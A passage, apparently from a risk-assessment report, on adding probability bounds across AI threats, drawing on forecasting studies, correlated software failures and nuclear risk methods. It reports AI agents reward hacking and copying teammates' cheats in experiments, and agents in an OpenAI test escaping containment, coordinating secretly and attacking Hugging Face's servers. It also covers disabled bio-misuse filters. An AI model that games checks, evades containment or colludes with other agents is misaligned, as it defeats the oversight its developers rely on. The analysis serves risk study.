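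Subadditivity shows that two estimates are inconsistent, but not which is closer to the truth. In the mortality statistics that Slovic and colleagues use, disease accounts for about 92% of deaths from disease, accidents, homicide and suicide (own arithmetic). For natural causes, the 73% sum of the parts was therefore closer than the 58% estimate for the whole. For unnatural causes, the true share is about 8%, so both estimates were too high, and the 53% sum of the parts was further off than the 32% for the whole. A developer whose separate estimates add up to more than its overall estimate can't conclude that the sum is the one to correct.

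Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski disagree with part of support theory. They suspected that people understand a category narrowly, through its typical members, and compared short descriptions of events with longer ones that covered the same cases. They did not find the effect the theory predicts. Their objection concerns longer wording within one question, whereas per-threat bounds come from separate questions to separate teams, which is closer to the students' separate estimates for heart disease and cancer.

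Support theory applies only to bounds that rest on judgement. A bound calculated from thousands of clean trials does not change when somebody describes the threat in more detail. But most AI estimates rely partly on judgement, for instance about how many people would attempt an attack.

Splitting categories inflates the sum and missing pathways lower it, but these errors have different causes, so they cancel only by luck. Suppose the four bounds in the invented example are inflated by the same ratio as the estimates for natural causes, 73 to 58. The listed pathways would then really add up to 0.79%, and the stated 1.0% would contain an excess of 0.21 points. If the missing pathways have a probability of 0.05%, the stated sum is too high. If they have a probability of 0.5%, the total could be 1.29% and the stated sum is too low (own arithmetic). Splitting the listed threats more finely might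 raise the stated sum, but it would not identify missing pathways such as a chemical weapon or a faulty dam sensor.

### A tournament that asked for the total and its parts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier prediction contests. They estimated the chances of catastrophe and extinction by 2100, both from all causes and from separate causes, and worked in teams that tried to persuade one another. The tournament defined catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

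The table compares median answers. The single causes are the three largest human-caused ones, and the experts on each are specialists in that cause.

| Median forecast for 2100 | AI | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Sum of the three (own arithmetic) | Total, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.01% | 0.46% | 1% |
| Extinction, experts | 3% | 0.55% | 1% | 4.55% | 6% |
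| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 2.13% | 4% | 0.8% | 6.9% | 9% |
| Catastrophe, experts | 12% | 8% | 3% | 23% | 20% |

The superforecasters' total for extinction is about twice the sum of its three main parts, so their residual term appears to be about as large as those parts combined. For the experts' catastrophe estimates, the sum is higher than the total, even though it leaves out natural pandemics and all other causes. Missing branches may have contributed to the first result and subadditivity to the second.

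But medians can do this even when every forecaster is consistent. Suppose there are three forecasters and three threats that never coincide. If each forecaster gives 3% to a different threat and 0% to the others, the median for every threat is 0%, but every forecaster's total is 3%. If each forecaster instead gives 0% to a different threat and 3% to the other two, the median for every threat is 3%, so the medians add up to 9%, but every forecaster's total is 6% (own arithmetic). The same thing happened with percentiles, since the median is the 50th percentile.

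Means do add, and in the imaginary cases the mean forecasts for the three threats sum to exactly 3% and 6%. However, one participant with an extreme answer can dominate a mean. Another way to find out how much a group attributes to unlisted causes is to subtract each forecaster's estimates for the listed threats from that forecaster's total, then take the median of the differences. This requires the individual answers, and it is impossible when different specialists answer for different threats, as in the rows for experts. An AI developer usually can't do it either, because no member of its biological team has estimated the risk from sabotage.

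Nobody will be able to score the extinction forecasts for decades, if at all. The participants also made them before the release of ChatGPT, so the AI figures matter here for how they add up, not as current estimates.

### Being sure of an assumption

A bound that holds only if the company's security works needs an extra term for the chance that it doesn't. That term depends on how sure someone is that the security works, and people who are very sure tend to be overconfident. In one of the experiments that Slovic and colleagues describe, 66 people judged which of two causes of death was more frequent and stated the odds that they were right. Answers given odds of 100 to 1 were right 73% of the time, when they should have been right 99% of the time. Answers given odds of a million to one were right 90% of the time. A second group first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and odds, and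 their answers at odds of 50 to 1 or more were right 83% of the time.

The questions were harder than they looked. Almost a third of the respondents gave odds above 50 to 1 to the false statement that homicide kills more people than suicide. An engineer who vouches for a login system knows the subject much better than these respondents knew theirs, but expertise doesn't always prevent overconfidence. Researchers asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers how high an embankment could be built before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that was meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges did.

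The developer discussed earlier based its bounds on seven assumptions, each 99.3% certain, so the correction was 4.9 percentage points. If each assumption were only 90% certain, the correction would be 70 points and the ceiling would be useless (own arithmetic).

### Separately written programs that fail together

The seven engineers were all wrong about the same embankment, and asking more of them might not have helped if they all relied on the same theory. Computer scientists have measured this kind of shared error. Some engineers had hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two fail on the same input is the product of their two small failure probabilities, and the majority output will almost always be right.

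John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately from one specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on the same million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. On 1,255 inputs, at least two versions failed together. Independent failures would have produced fewer than 130 such inputs (own arithmetic), and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption. The programmers had worked separately but tended to go wrong on the same difficult cases, and on two inputs eight of the 27 versions failed.

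Shared errors affected multiplication much more than addition. The failure rates of the 27 versions add up to about 1.9%, and at least one version failed on about 1.65% of the inputs, so the sum was about 15% too high, an error on the safe side. Multiplying the rates to estimate the chance of two versions failing together gave a figure about ten times too low (own arithmetic).

Shared errors therefore make a developer's sum unreliable mainly where someone has multiplied probabilities, either within an entry or along a compound scenario. Suppose a catastrophe requires both the monitoring and the access controls to fail, and each fails in 5% of years. If the failures are independent, both occur in 0.25% of years. If they coincide ten times as often, the figure is 2.5%, more than twice the sum of all four bounds in the invented example (own arithmetic).

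The factor of ten is specific to this program and these students. Knight and Leveson say that their result depends on the application they chose, and a developer can't use it to estimate how often two safeguards will fail together. It shows that separate teams and separate work are not enough to establish independence. Safety teams inside one AI company are probably less independent than the students were, since they share managers, tools and often the AI model that helps write their code.

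### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Unlike the student programs, AI agents can influence one another when they work in teams and read each other's output. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to see whether cheating spreads between them. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, and one of the tests that checked its code contained a wrong answer, so correct code failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents that could not finish the task to stop and explain why, so an agent that passed the faulty test had cheated.

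When working alone, 7% of the agents cheated. In teams, a shared record showed everyone's code and whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected it. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planting one cheater in each network. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. In these networks, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

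In a compound scenario, the probability of a second failure can therefore depend almost entirely on whether the first one happened. With GPT-4.1, 9% of agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat and 86% when it contained one. If the agents were independent, the chance that three in a row all cheat would be 9% × 9% × 9%, or 0.07%. If each agent sees the previous one's accepted cheat, the chance is about 9% × 86% × 86%, or 6.7%, which is roughly 90 times as high (own arithmetic), and this ratio grows with each additional agent.

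The 7% figure also depended on the agents' instructions. In teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was any cheat to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. A bound that a developer gets by testing one copy of a model at a time therefore doesn't cover deployment in teams.

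Catching the first cheat only partly restored the original odds of cheating. An AI reviewer approved just one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated themselves. An analyst drawing a scenario tree would therefore be wrong to treat the branch where the reviewer succeeds as if nobody had cheated. Most of the cheats came from the same model as the reviewer, though, so copies of one model need not fail together when they have different jobs.

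Dependence between agents can also reduce risk. In one experiment, a single cheater in the record led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, the number fell to 12, and with two warnings it fell to 2. But once the automatic check had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the warnings.

These rates vary too much between settings to use as inputs for another system. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated when they moved on to a second problem. Every task was a programming exercise with one bad test, and breaking a rule to pass it harms nobody. This is very different from agents helping each other sabotage a company, and in no experiment did one agent's misconduct have to defeat a real safeguard. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most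 of the experiments. Those experiments measure how likely a second failure is after a first, but estimating the sabotage row in the invented example also requires the chance that a first failure occurs in real use.

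## What nuclear risk assessment shows about summing hazards

Nuclear engineers have spent half a century estimating how often a first failure occurs and how often others follow. They add the risks from equipment faults, fires, earthquakes and storms into one figure for a reactor, and many regulators compare that figure with a limit. This method, probabilistic risk assessment, is the closest existing model for totaling risk across AI threats.

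### From failed parts to a core damage frequency

Analysts usually report the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that overheat and damage the fuel. They start from an initiating event, such as loss of grid power, and multiply its frequency by the probability that the systems meant to handle it all fail. If a reactor loses grid power once in 20 years and cooling then fails one time in 10,000, that scenario contributes five core damage accidents per million years (own arithmetic).

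Analysts draw a fault tree to find out how cooling can fail, and software extracts the tree's minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to make cooling fail, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed.

In a hypothetical plant that has lost grid power, either a diesel generator alone or a battery and a steam-driven pump together can keep the reactor cool. Cooling therefore fails if the diesel and the battery fail, or if the diesel and the pump fail. These two combinations are the minimal cut sets, and both include the diesel.

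There are two usual ways to combine them. The rare-event approximation adds the probabilities of the cut sets. The minimal cut set upper bound treats the cut sets as if they were independent, and subtracts from 1 the probability that none of them occurs. The table compares both with the exact answer when the three parts fail independently (own arithmetic):

| Chance that each part fails | Rare-event approximation | Minimal cut set upper bound | Exact |
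|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0200% | 0.0200% | 0.0199% |
| 10% | 2.00% | 1.99% | 1.90% |
| 80% | 128% | 87.0% | 76.8% |

The rare-event approximation is the union bound applied to cut sets, so it is never too low for the cut sets on the list. The minimal cut set upper bound is tighter, but it is guaranteed not to be too low only under extra conditions. It holds when the parts fail independently and the cut sets contain only failures, because shared parts then make the cut sets tend to occur together. It can be slightly too low when cut sets exclude each other. For example, if the rules forbid maintenance on two pumps at once, "pump A is in maintenance and pump B fails" cannot coincide with "pump B is in maintenance and pump A fails". The plain sum is then exact, and the minimal cut set upper bound is just below it.

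The 80% row resembles a severe earthquake, when most equipment is likely to break. Earthquake models are hard to calculate mainly because the rare-event approximation fails, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2021 guidance, *Risk Aggregation for Nuclear Installations*. To keep large models manageable, analysts also discard cut sets below a chosen probability, which leaves a small residual out of the sum.

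### When identical parts fail together

The larger danger is in multiplying probabilities within a cut set. If each of two pumps fails 1% of the times the plant needs it, assuming independence gives a 0.01% chance that both fail. But the pumps may have the same design fault, or the same technician may have put the wrong oil in both. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and the student programs that failed on the same inputs had the same problem.

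The beta-factor model, which dates from the 1970s, assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures come from causes that disable every copy at once, and that the rest are independent. If two pumps each fail 1% of the time and β is 10%, a common generic value, a shared cause disables both 0.1% of the time, and each fails independently 0.9% of the time. The chance that both fail is then 0.1% + 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.108%, which is about 11 times the 0.01% chance if all failures were independent.

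Adding a third pump hardly helps. If the pumps failed independently, it would cut the chance of total failure to 0.0001%, but in the beta-factor model the chance stays at about 0.1%, a thousand times higher (own arithmetic). Analysts include the common cause in the fault tree as a separate event, which forms a cut set by itself. They can then add up the cut sets' probabilities as before.

The model is crude for larger groups because it assumes that a common cause always disables every copy. More detailed models allow a common cause to disable only some copies, such as two out of four, but the data they need are often scarce. For the two AI safeguards discussed earlier, monitoring and access controls that each fail in 5% of years, a β of 10% would raise the chance of both failing from 0.25% to 0.70% (own arithmetic). Nobody has measured β for such safeguards, so 0.70% is only an illustration.

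### Adding hazards and operating states

The IAEA guidance lists three assumptions behind current models. Initiating events occur at random at a constant average rate, regardless of past events. Equipment that must respond on demand has the same probability of failing each time, regardless of earlier outcomes. Accident scenarios are independent of each other. A scenario's frequency is therefore the product of its initiating event's frequency and the later failure probabilities, and the core damage frequency is the sum of the scenario frequencies.

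A frequency is an expected count, and a probability is the chance of at least one event. Under the first assumption, a frequency of λ per year gives a yearly probability of 1 − e^(−λ). At λ = 0.01 the probability is 0.995%, so the distinction matters little for rare accidents (own arithmetic).

The frequencies are uncertain, often by a factor of several, but their means still add, for the same reason that expected harms do. Regulators usually compare means with their ceilings, which avoids the problems of adding percentiles. The IAEA notes that the mean can lie at a very high percentile of its distribution, so it may not look like a typical value.

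Adding mean probabilities gives the correct mean for the sum, but multiplying them doesn't always give the correct mean for the product. Suppose a plant has two identical valves, and analysts think it equally likely that valves of that type fail 0.1% or 1.9% of the time. The mean failure rate is 1%, and multiplying the means gives a 0.01% chance that both valves fail. The correct mean is the average of 0.1% squared and 1.9% squared, which is 0.018%, almost twice as high (own arithmetic). The error arises even if the valves fail independently at any given failure rate, because the same unknown rate applies to both. An AI developer faces the same problem if it is unsure how easily attackers can bypass its filters and uses its mean estimate of the bypass probability at two steps of one scenario.

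A reactor can't be at full power and shut down for refuelling at once, so analysts multiply each state's frequency by the share of the year the plant spends in it before adding them. If the frequency is 20 per million years at full power and 50 per million years during shutdown, and shutdown takes up a tenth of the year, the total is 18 + 5 = 23 per million years (own arithmetic).

The IAEA returns to an early study of the Indian Point plant in New York State to show how the uncertainties combine. The study put equipment faults, fires, high winds and earthquakes on one chart, and the IAEA approximates each hazard's uncertainty by a lognormal distribution. In other examples, with invented plants, it adds the hazards by Monte Carlo simulation. The total is more uncertain than any single hazard in absolute terms but can be less uncertain relative to its size. For example, if four equal hazards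 each have a 95th percentile five times the median, the ratio for their total is only about 2.6 (own arithmetic, using a standard approximation). When the IAEA makes the earthquake and wind estimates much more uncertain, the total becomes more uncertain too.

The agency also warns against adding estimates of very different quality, such as a detailed figure for equipment faults and a deliberately high one for earthquakes. As with uneven caution in AI bounds, the sum is still a valid upper bound but a poor guide to priorities. In the IAEA's example, failures of one component contribute to 10% of the earthquake risk and 40% of the risk from equipment faults. If earthquakes make up 80% of the total risk, the component contributes to 16% of the total. If the earthquake figure is ten times too high, correcting it raises the component's share to 31%, about twice as much (own arithmetic).

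A cautious risk estimate can make a change look safer than it is. If analysts assume that a strong earthquake always destroys the building, removing a backup pump adds nothing to the calculated earthquake risk. The IAEA therefore wants decision makers to see the total along with its breakdown by hazard and the quality of each estimate.

Hazard definitions overlap, as AI pathways do. The model for equipment faults often includes loss of grid power from storms, and a separate model of high winds may count the same storms again. Tsunamis from nearby earthquakes belong in the earthquake model and those from distant earthquakes in the flood model, but the IAEA reports that analysts have no settled way to decide which earthquakes count as distant. To add wind, rain and their combination without double counting, the wind model should cover only wind without heavy rain, and the rain model only rain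 without strong wind.

### Two reactors on one site

Many sites have several reactors, but regulators have traditionally assessed each one separately. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tried to combine the risks for a site with two nearly identical reactors, their spent fuel pools and a store of dry casks. *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project* (Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2025) starts from the formula for two events, in which the frequency of core damage at the site is the sum of the two reactors' frequencies minus the frequency of accidents that damage both.

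*NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026) describes how the team searched for links between the two reactors, in three phases, before estimating the joint frequency. The first phase covered initiating events that could shut down both reactors, and the second covered shared resources and connected equipment. The third covered identical components, physical proximity, common staff and procedures, accidents that spread from one reactor to the other, and hazards that strike both. The team found few links. The reactors share electrical switchyards, an alternative power source and some emergency water supplies, and certain fires could spread through connected buildings.

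Next, the team took the cut sets that make up about 95% of one reactor's core damage frequency for each shared event. For each cut set it chose a coupling factor, which is roughly the probability that the same failure also occurs at the other reactor. Most common-cause failures got 0.2. The largest groups of identical parts, such as the service-water pumps, got 1.0, as did cut sets with a single earthquake failure. The joint frequency for each cut set is:

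joint frequency = F × r × (c + p − c × p)

F is the frequency of the cut set at one reactor, r is the share of initiating events that affect both, c is the coupling factor, and p is the chance that the same initiating event leads to core damage at the other reactor through unrelated failures. For storms that cut off grid power, r is 62.5% and p is about 0.23%. With a coupling factor of 0.2, the joint frequency is 12.6% of F. Without coupling it would be 0.14% of F, almost 90 times lower (own arithmetic). The team then scaled up the result to allow for the cut sets it had not reviewed.

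The table gives some of the results per million years of reactor operation. Earthquake strength is the peak ground acceleration, in multiples of gravity (g).

| Initiating event | Core damage at one reactor | Core damage at both | Both as a share of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of grid power from weather | 9.0 | 0.45 | 5% |
| High winds | 13.8 | 0.79 | 6% |
| Loss of service water | 8.8 | 3.2 | 37% |
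| Earthquake, 0.3–0.5 g | 1.2 | 0.12 | 10% |
| Earthquake, 0.7–0.9 g | 2.4 | 1.9 | 76% |
| Earthquake, 1.1–1.5 g | 1.8 | 1.7 | 98% |
| All events that can affect both | 125 | 13 | 10% |

Adding the two reactors' frequencies gives 250 per million years for these events, about 5% more than the 237 the formula gives. Multiplying them as if the reactors were independent would put the chance of core damage at both in the same year at about 0.016 per million, more than 800 times too low (own arithmetic). As with the student programs, dependence has little effect on the sum but makes the product far too low to use.

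It also changes which hazard matters most. Earthquakes account for about 9% of one reactor's accident frequency in this list, but 53% of the frequency of accidents that damage both reactors (own arithmetic). A safety team that ranked hazards by their share of the single-reactor sum would therefore give earthquakes low priority.

The coupling factors are rough. Cooper and Kuritzky explain that the team deliberately chose high values because records of large common-cause failures are scarce. As a check, Cooper and colleagues also calculated the joint frequency under complete independence and complete dependence. For weather-related losses of grid power, the results are 0.013 per million years under independence and 5.6 under dependence, compared with the team's estimate of 0.45.

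A high coupling factor gives a cautious estimate of how often both reactors fail, but subtracting that estimate can make the site total too low. As with Hunter's method, only a lower bound on the overlap is safe to subtract. Here the error is at most 13 per million out of 250, but an AI developer with strongly overlapping pathways could subtract far more.

The study is also limited to the plant as it was in 2012, and it covers joint accidents only when both reactors are running. In a separate calculation with newer seals and portable emergency equipment, the frequency of joint accidents fell by half. The team never calculated a total for the whole site because there were too many combinations of releases from several sources.

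*NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes the analysis of one compound scenario. After an earthquake of 1.1–1.5 g, crews would have about 10 hours to add water to the fuel pools and about 22 hours to start an emergency spray in the reactors. Both jobs need the same portable pumps, water tanks and operators. After weaker earthquakes, crews could leave the pools for days, and after stronger ones nobody could reach them. Competition for people and equipment is therefore most serious at an intermediate strength. Separate models of the reactors and the pools would miss this competition if each assumed that the crew was free.

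### Fukushima and combinations of hazards

At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in March 2011, several reactors needed the same crews and equipment at once. An earthquake cut off grid power, and about 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators and electrical equipment. The fuel in three of the six reactors melted. The explosion at the first reactor damaged cables and hoses that workers had laid for neighbouring reactors. Hydrogen from the third reactor passed through shared ventilation pipes into the building of the fourth, which had no fuel in its core, and exploded there. But links between reactors also helped, since one surviving diesel generator at the sixth reactor supplied power to the fifth.

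Someone modelling only the second reactor at Fukushima Daiichi would have had no reason to include an explosion next door. Adding the risks from three such models would overstate the total by double-counting accidents that one tsunami causes at several reactors, and understate it by leaving out the damage each reactor did to the others. The tsunami estimate was a more basic error that no method of addition could have corrected. The plant's owner had prepared for waves of about 6 metres, but the waves that flooded the site reached about 14 metres.

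Since the accident, engineers have worked on combinations of hazards, which are too numerous to study one by one. Choi, Itoi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Standardizing Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures for Combined External Hazards*, propose a four-stage filter for Japanese plants. They sort the 25 hazards left after a preliminary screening into 16 groups, which reduces the number of pairs from 300 to 120 (own arithmetic). Analysts then discard pairs that clearly don't matter, for example because the two hazards can't physically coincide.

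For each remaining pair, analysts first assume that it leads straight to core damage and estimate only how often it would occur. If that frequency is negligible, they can drop the pair without studying the plant. The last two stages look in more detail at how the buildings, equipment and operators would respond.

The filter keeps some hazards that are harmless by themselves. A chemical spill from a road accident near the plant might be too minor to assess separately, but it could keep operators from reaching equipment after an earthquake. Choi and colleagues also account for damage from an earlier hazard that remains when a later one strikes. An AI developer could use the same shortcut in its interaction matrix. If two events coincide in at most 0.001% of years, the developer can add 0.001% to the sum without working out what would follow.

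### Predicted and observed accidents

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated about one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the time of Fukushima, the world's commercial reactors had run for a total of about 14,500 years, so about 0.7 core melts would have been expected at that rate. Five reactors had melted, including one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986, and three at Fukushima.

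The size of the prediction's error depends on how the melts are counted. Five melted reactors give a rate of one per 2,900 reactor-years, but the three at Fukushima had a common cause, and counting them as one accident gives three accidents, or one per 4,800 reactor-years or so. Adding, say, five partial melts at early reactors to the original five would raise the rate to one per 1,450. If the true rate were one per 20,000, the probability of three or more independent accidents would be about 4%, and of five or more about 0.1% (own arithmetic). Treating the Fukushima melts as independent therefore makes the evidence against the prediction look about 40 times stronger.

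NRC staff took up the dispute in NUREG-2201 (2016), a report that answers common questions about probabilistic risk assessment. A worldwide average mixes reactor designs, sites and safety rules. The 1975 estimate came from two American plants, and Chernobyl had a very different design. Plants have also changed after each accident, so the past rate may overstate the present one. But an assessment can omit the accident that eventually happens, while the historical record includes it. Counting five melted reactors and counting three accidents are both legitimate. The sum of the frequencies for separate reactors predicts how many reactors will melt, so it should be compared with five. Three is closer to the number of independent pieces of evidence.

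Regulators also learn from near misses. When equipment fails at a plant, analysts can calculate the probability that the event would have led to core damage, then add up these probabilities across many events. The IAEA considers the sum a useful index but not another estimate of the core damage frequency.

Aviation regulators used the accident record to limit the probability of each kind of catastrophic failure. Large airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million flight hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided this total equally among them, so each must have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The addition is sound, but the total depends on the assumed count. If an aircraft had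 1,000 such conditions, each could meet the rule while the total was still one in a million. A uniform ceiling for AI threats has the same weakness, because the total risk it allows depends on the number of threats.

### What carries over to AI

The rules for adding hazard probabilities also apply to AI, because they come from probability theory. So do the practices of searching for links between hazards in fixed categories, quickly screening pairs of hazards, and showing the breakdown beside the total. An AI developer could use the NRC team's categories almost unchanged to check which pathways share a triggering event, a safeguard, a component, a team or a supplier.

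The numbers are harder to transfer to AI. Nuclear analysts have decades of records on how often pumps fail to start, and their estimates of core damage frequency rest on thousands of such observations. An AI developer can measure how often its filters miss a harmful request, but it has no comparable record of how often a capable group attempts a biological attack. Even with the nuclear records, the NRC team had to choose its coupling factors largely by judgement.

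Reactors also change slowly. The NRC began its project in 2011, modeled the plant as it was in 2012 and published the results for the whole site in 2025. The delay was acceptable because the plant was still running and a separate calculation could cover the main changes. A frontier AI model may have several successors within a year, so a developer needs a method it can repeat quickly, even if it is cruder.

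The most important difference is that a reactor has no adversary. Multiplying failure probabilities assumes that failures coincide by chance, but an attacker can wait until the monitoring is down and then try the access controls. Attackers also learn from failed attempts, which violates the IAEA's assumption that the past has no effect on the rate of future events. Cooper and colleagues exclude security-related events from their project, but all four pathways in the invented example involve deliberate action by people or the model.

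Copies of one AI model have the same weights, so a trick that defeats the safeguards of one copy will probably defeat those of the others. The closest nuclear parallel is the 98% row of the table, where an earthquake that damages one reactor almost always damages the other. Developers should therefore assume a coupling factor of 1.0 when they multiply probabilities along a compound scenario, unless they have evidence to the contrary.

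## AI incidents in which several threat models met

AI developers lack the decades of accident records that nuclear analysts rely on, but in 2026 companies disclosed three incidents that did not fit within a single threat model. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a safety test. Anthropic found that its filters against biological misuse had not been running on some of its traffic. Hackers attacked the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using one of its own AI tools. Comparing each incident with a list of threats shows whether it would have been counted once, twice or not at all.

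### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could attack software. It ran the test, called ExploitGym, in an isolated environment and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to measure the models' full ability. AI agents running on the two models escaped the environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

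*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Two of the three researchers work for METR, an independent evaluator, and the third works for the safety lab Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and their main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

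The Hugging Face incident combined a dangerous capability, unintended behaviour and a containment failure. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that the capability was no surprise, since benchmarks and expert assessments had pointed to it, and treats the models' choice to use it as a separate matter.

How often a list counts the break-in depends on its wording. In the invented example it belongs under sabotage by the model, because the agents worked against their developer's intentions. It doesn't fall under cyberattack, because nobody used the model for an attack, as that row requires. California's Senate Bill 53 would cover the same kind of event twice if the harm were large enough, as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and as an escape from the developer's control. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the report Anthropic published in August,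 Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the report's eight pathways for misaligned AI are enough. The pathways centre on models that intend harm, for instance models that plant backdoors for their successors, whereas Mowshowitz sees most of the harm in the OpenAI case as incidental.

A list that counts the event once may still give it the wrong probability. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of all the agents (own arithmetic). Testing agents one at a time would therefore have revealed little about what a connected group would do. Comparing the two percentages overstates the message board's effect, though, because the agents that found it had usually been looking for a way to cheat already. Vaid's experiments are better evidence on that effect because Vaid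 planted the cheat.

The containment failures also shared a cause. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, one internal software service was part of both the barrier between agents and the barrier between agents and the internet, and both barriers failed at that service. Agents had already used the service to leave each other messages in May, and in late June they took administrator control of it. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI took the service offline on July 5, made repairs and resumed cyber testing on July 7, and agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

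The earlier failures may have made the later ones more likely. The research agents that restarted the messaging had trained during the weeks when the first message board was in use. On July 19, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, agents running on a different model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. An analyst could count these failures as one incident or as four, and the choice matters as it does for Fukushima, where three reactors melted down from a common cause.

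OpenAI also reports that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test can fall by more than a factor of 100 when they run with ChatGPT's standard software and instructions. A bound on sabotage risk measured under those conditions would not apply when the company tests for dangerous capabilities with the safeguards off. In this incident, a test needed to estimate cyber risk exposed the company to sabotage risk.

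Wijk and colleagues could not examine why the safeguards failed. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the *Brief independent investigation*, lists that question as out of scope, so the only account of the failure comes from OpenAI. The inquiry also wasn't fully independent of its subject. The investigators were short of time and relied on models from the GPT-5.6 family to read transcripts, although one model in that family had taken part in the attack. One of these AI-written accounts of a malicious act was "substantially misleading", according to a footnote that a reader quotes in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. The investigators had no specific evidence that the model had deliberately played down the act, but a blind spot shared by the models would be enough to weaken the check.

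### Biological filters that did not run

Anthropic's classifiers are programs meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), they did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. From May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026, about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges without them. One internal setting turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find a problem later without going back to the raw transcripts.

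A per-threat list would not have counted this gap, and it shouldn't have, because the gap is not a route to catastrophe. The route was already on the list, since "someone uses the model to help make or release a biological weapon" in the invented example includes contractors. The number depended on the assumption that the filters check all traffic, and that assumption failed. In the conditional-bound inequality, this failure is the event "not N".

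As with the weakened access controls, the fix is to raise the 0.4% to account for years with a gap. Adding a fifth row for "misuse by contractors" would leave the 0.4% based on the same assumption, and the next gap might be on another platform. If a developer had split biological misuse into ten pathways, it would have had to raise all ten estimates because of this one setting.

The logging failure matters as much as the blocking failure. In principle, a developer has two layers of protection, blocking to stop a dangerous request and logging to let staff find it afterwards. Here one setting switched off both, so multiplying their separate failure rates would have badly understated the chance of both failing.

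Anthropic then had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, scan everything the contractors had written for signs of harm, and the scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62, and 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. If each of the 50,000 people counts as one trial and the scan missed nothing, the 95% upper bound on the share who misused the models is 3/50,000, or 0.006%. Treating every exchange as a trial would give a bound about 2,700 times lower, but one person's exchanges are not independent (own arithmetic). The bound also does not apply to attackers who know about a gap and seek it out.

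A smaller incident on the same platforms did involve two threat models. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors had gained access to models outside their assigned work. One of the models, Mythos Preview, was among Anthropic's most capable and was exposed for about two weeks with no blocking by biological classifiers. Nobody took any weights, so a team estimating the risk of weight theft would not count the incident. A team estimating the risk of biological misuse would also leave it out if it considered only authorised users.

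Anthropic concluded from the classifier gap that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and it retroactively raised its risk rating for February. Revising upward was right. One failure can't show how often such assumptions fail, but it is strong evidence against any estimate near zero.

### The theft from Binance

In October 2026 hackers stole $6.34 billion from Binance. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) summarises the company's account. The breach began in June with malicious software on an engineer's computer. In September a second engineer fell for a fake job interview, and in late October the hackers reached two more computers and then the systems that authorise payments. The FBI blames a North Korean state group, and North Korea denies it.

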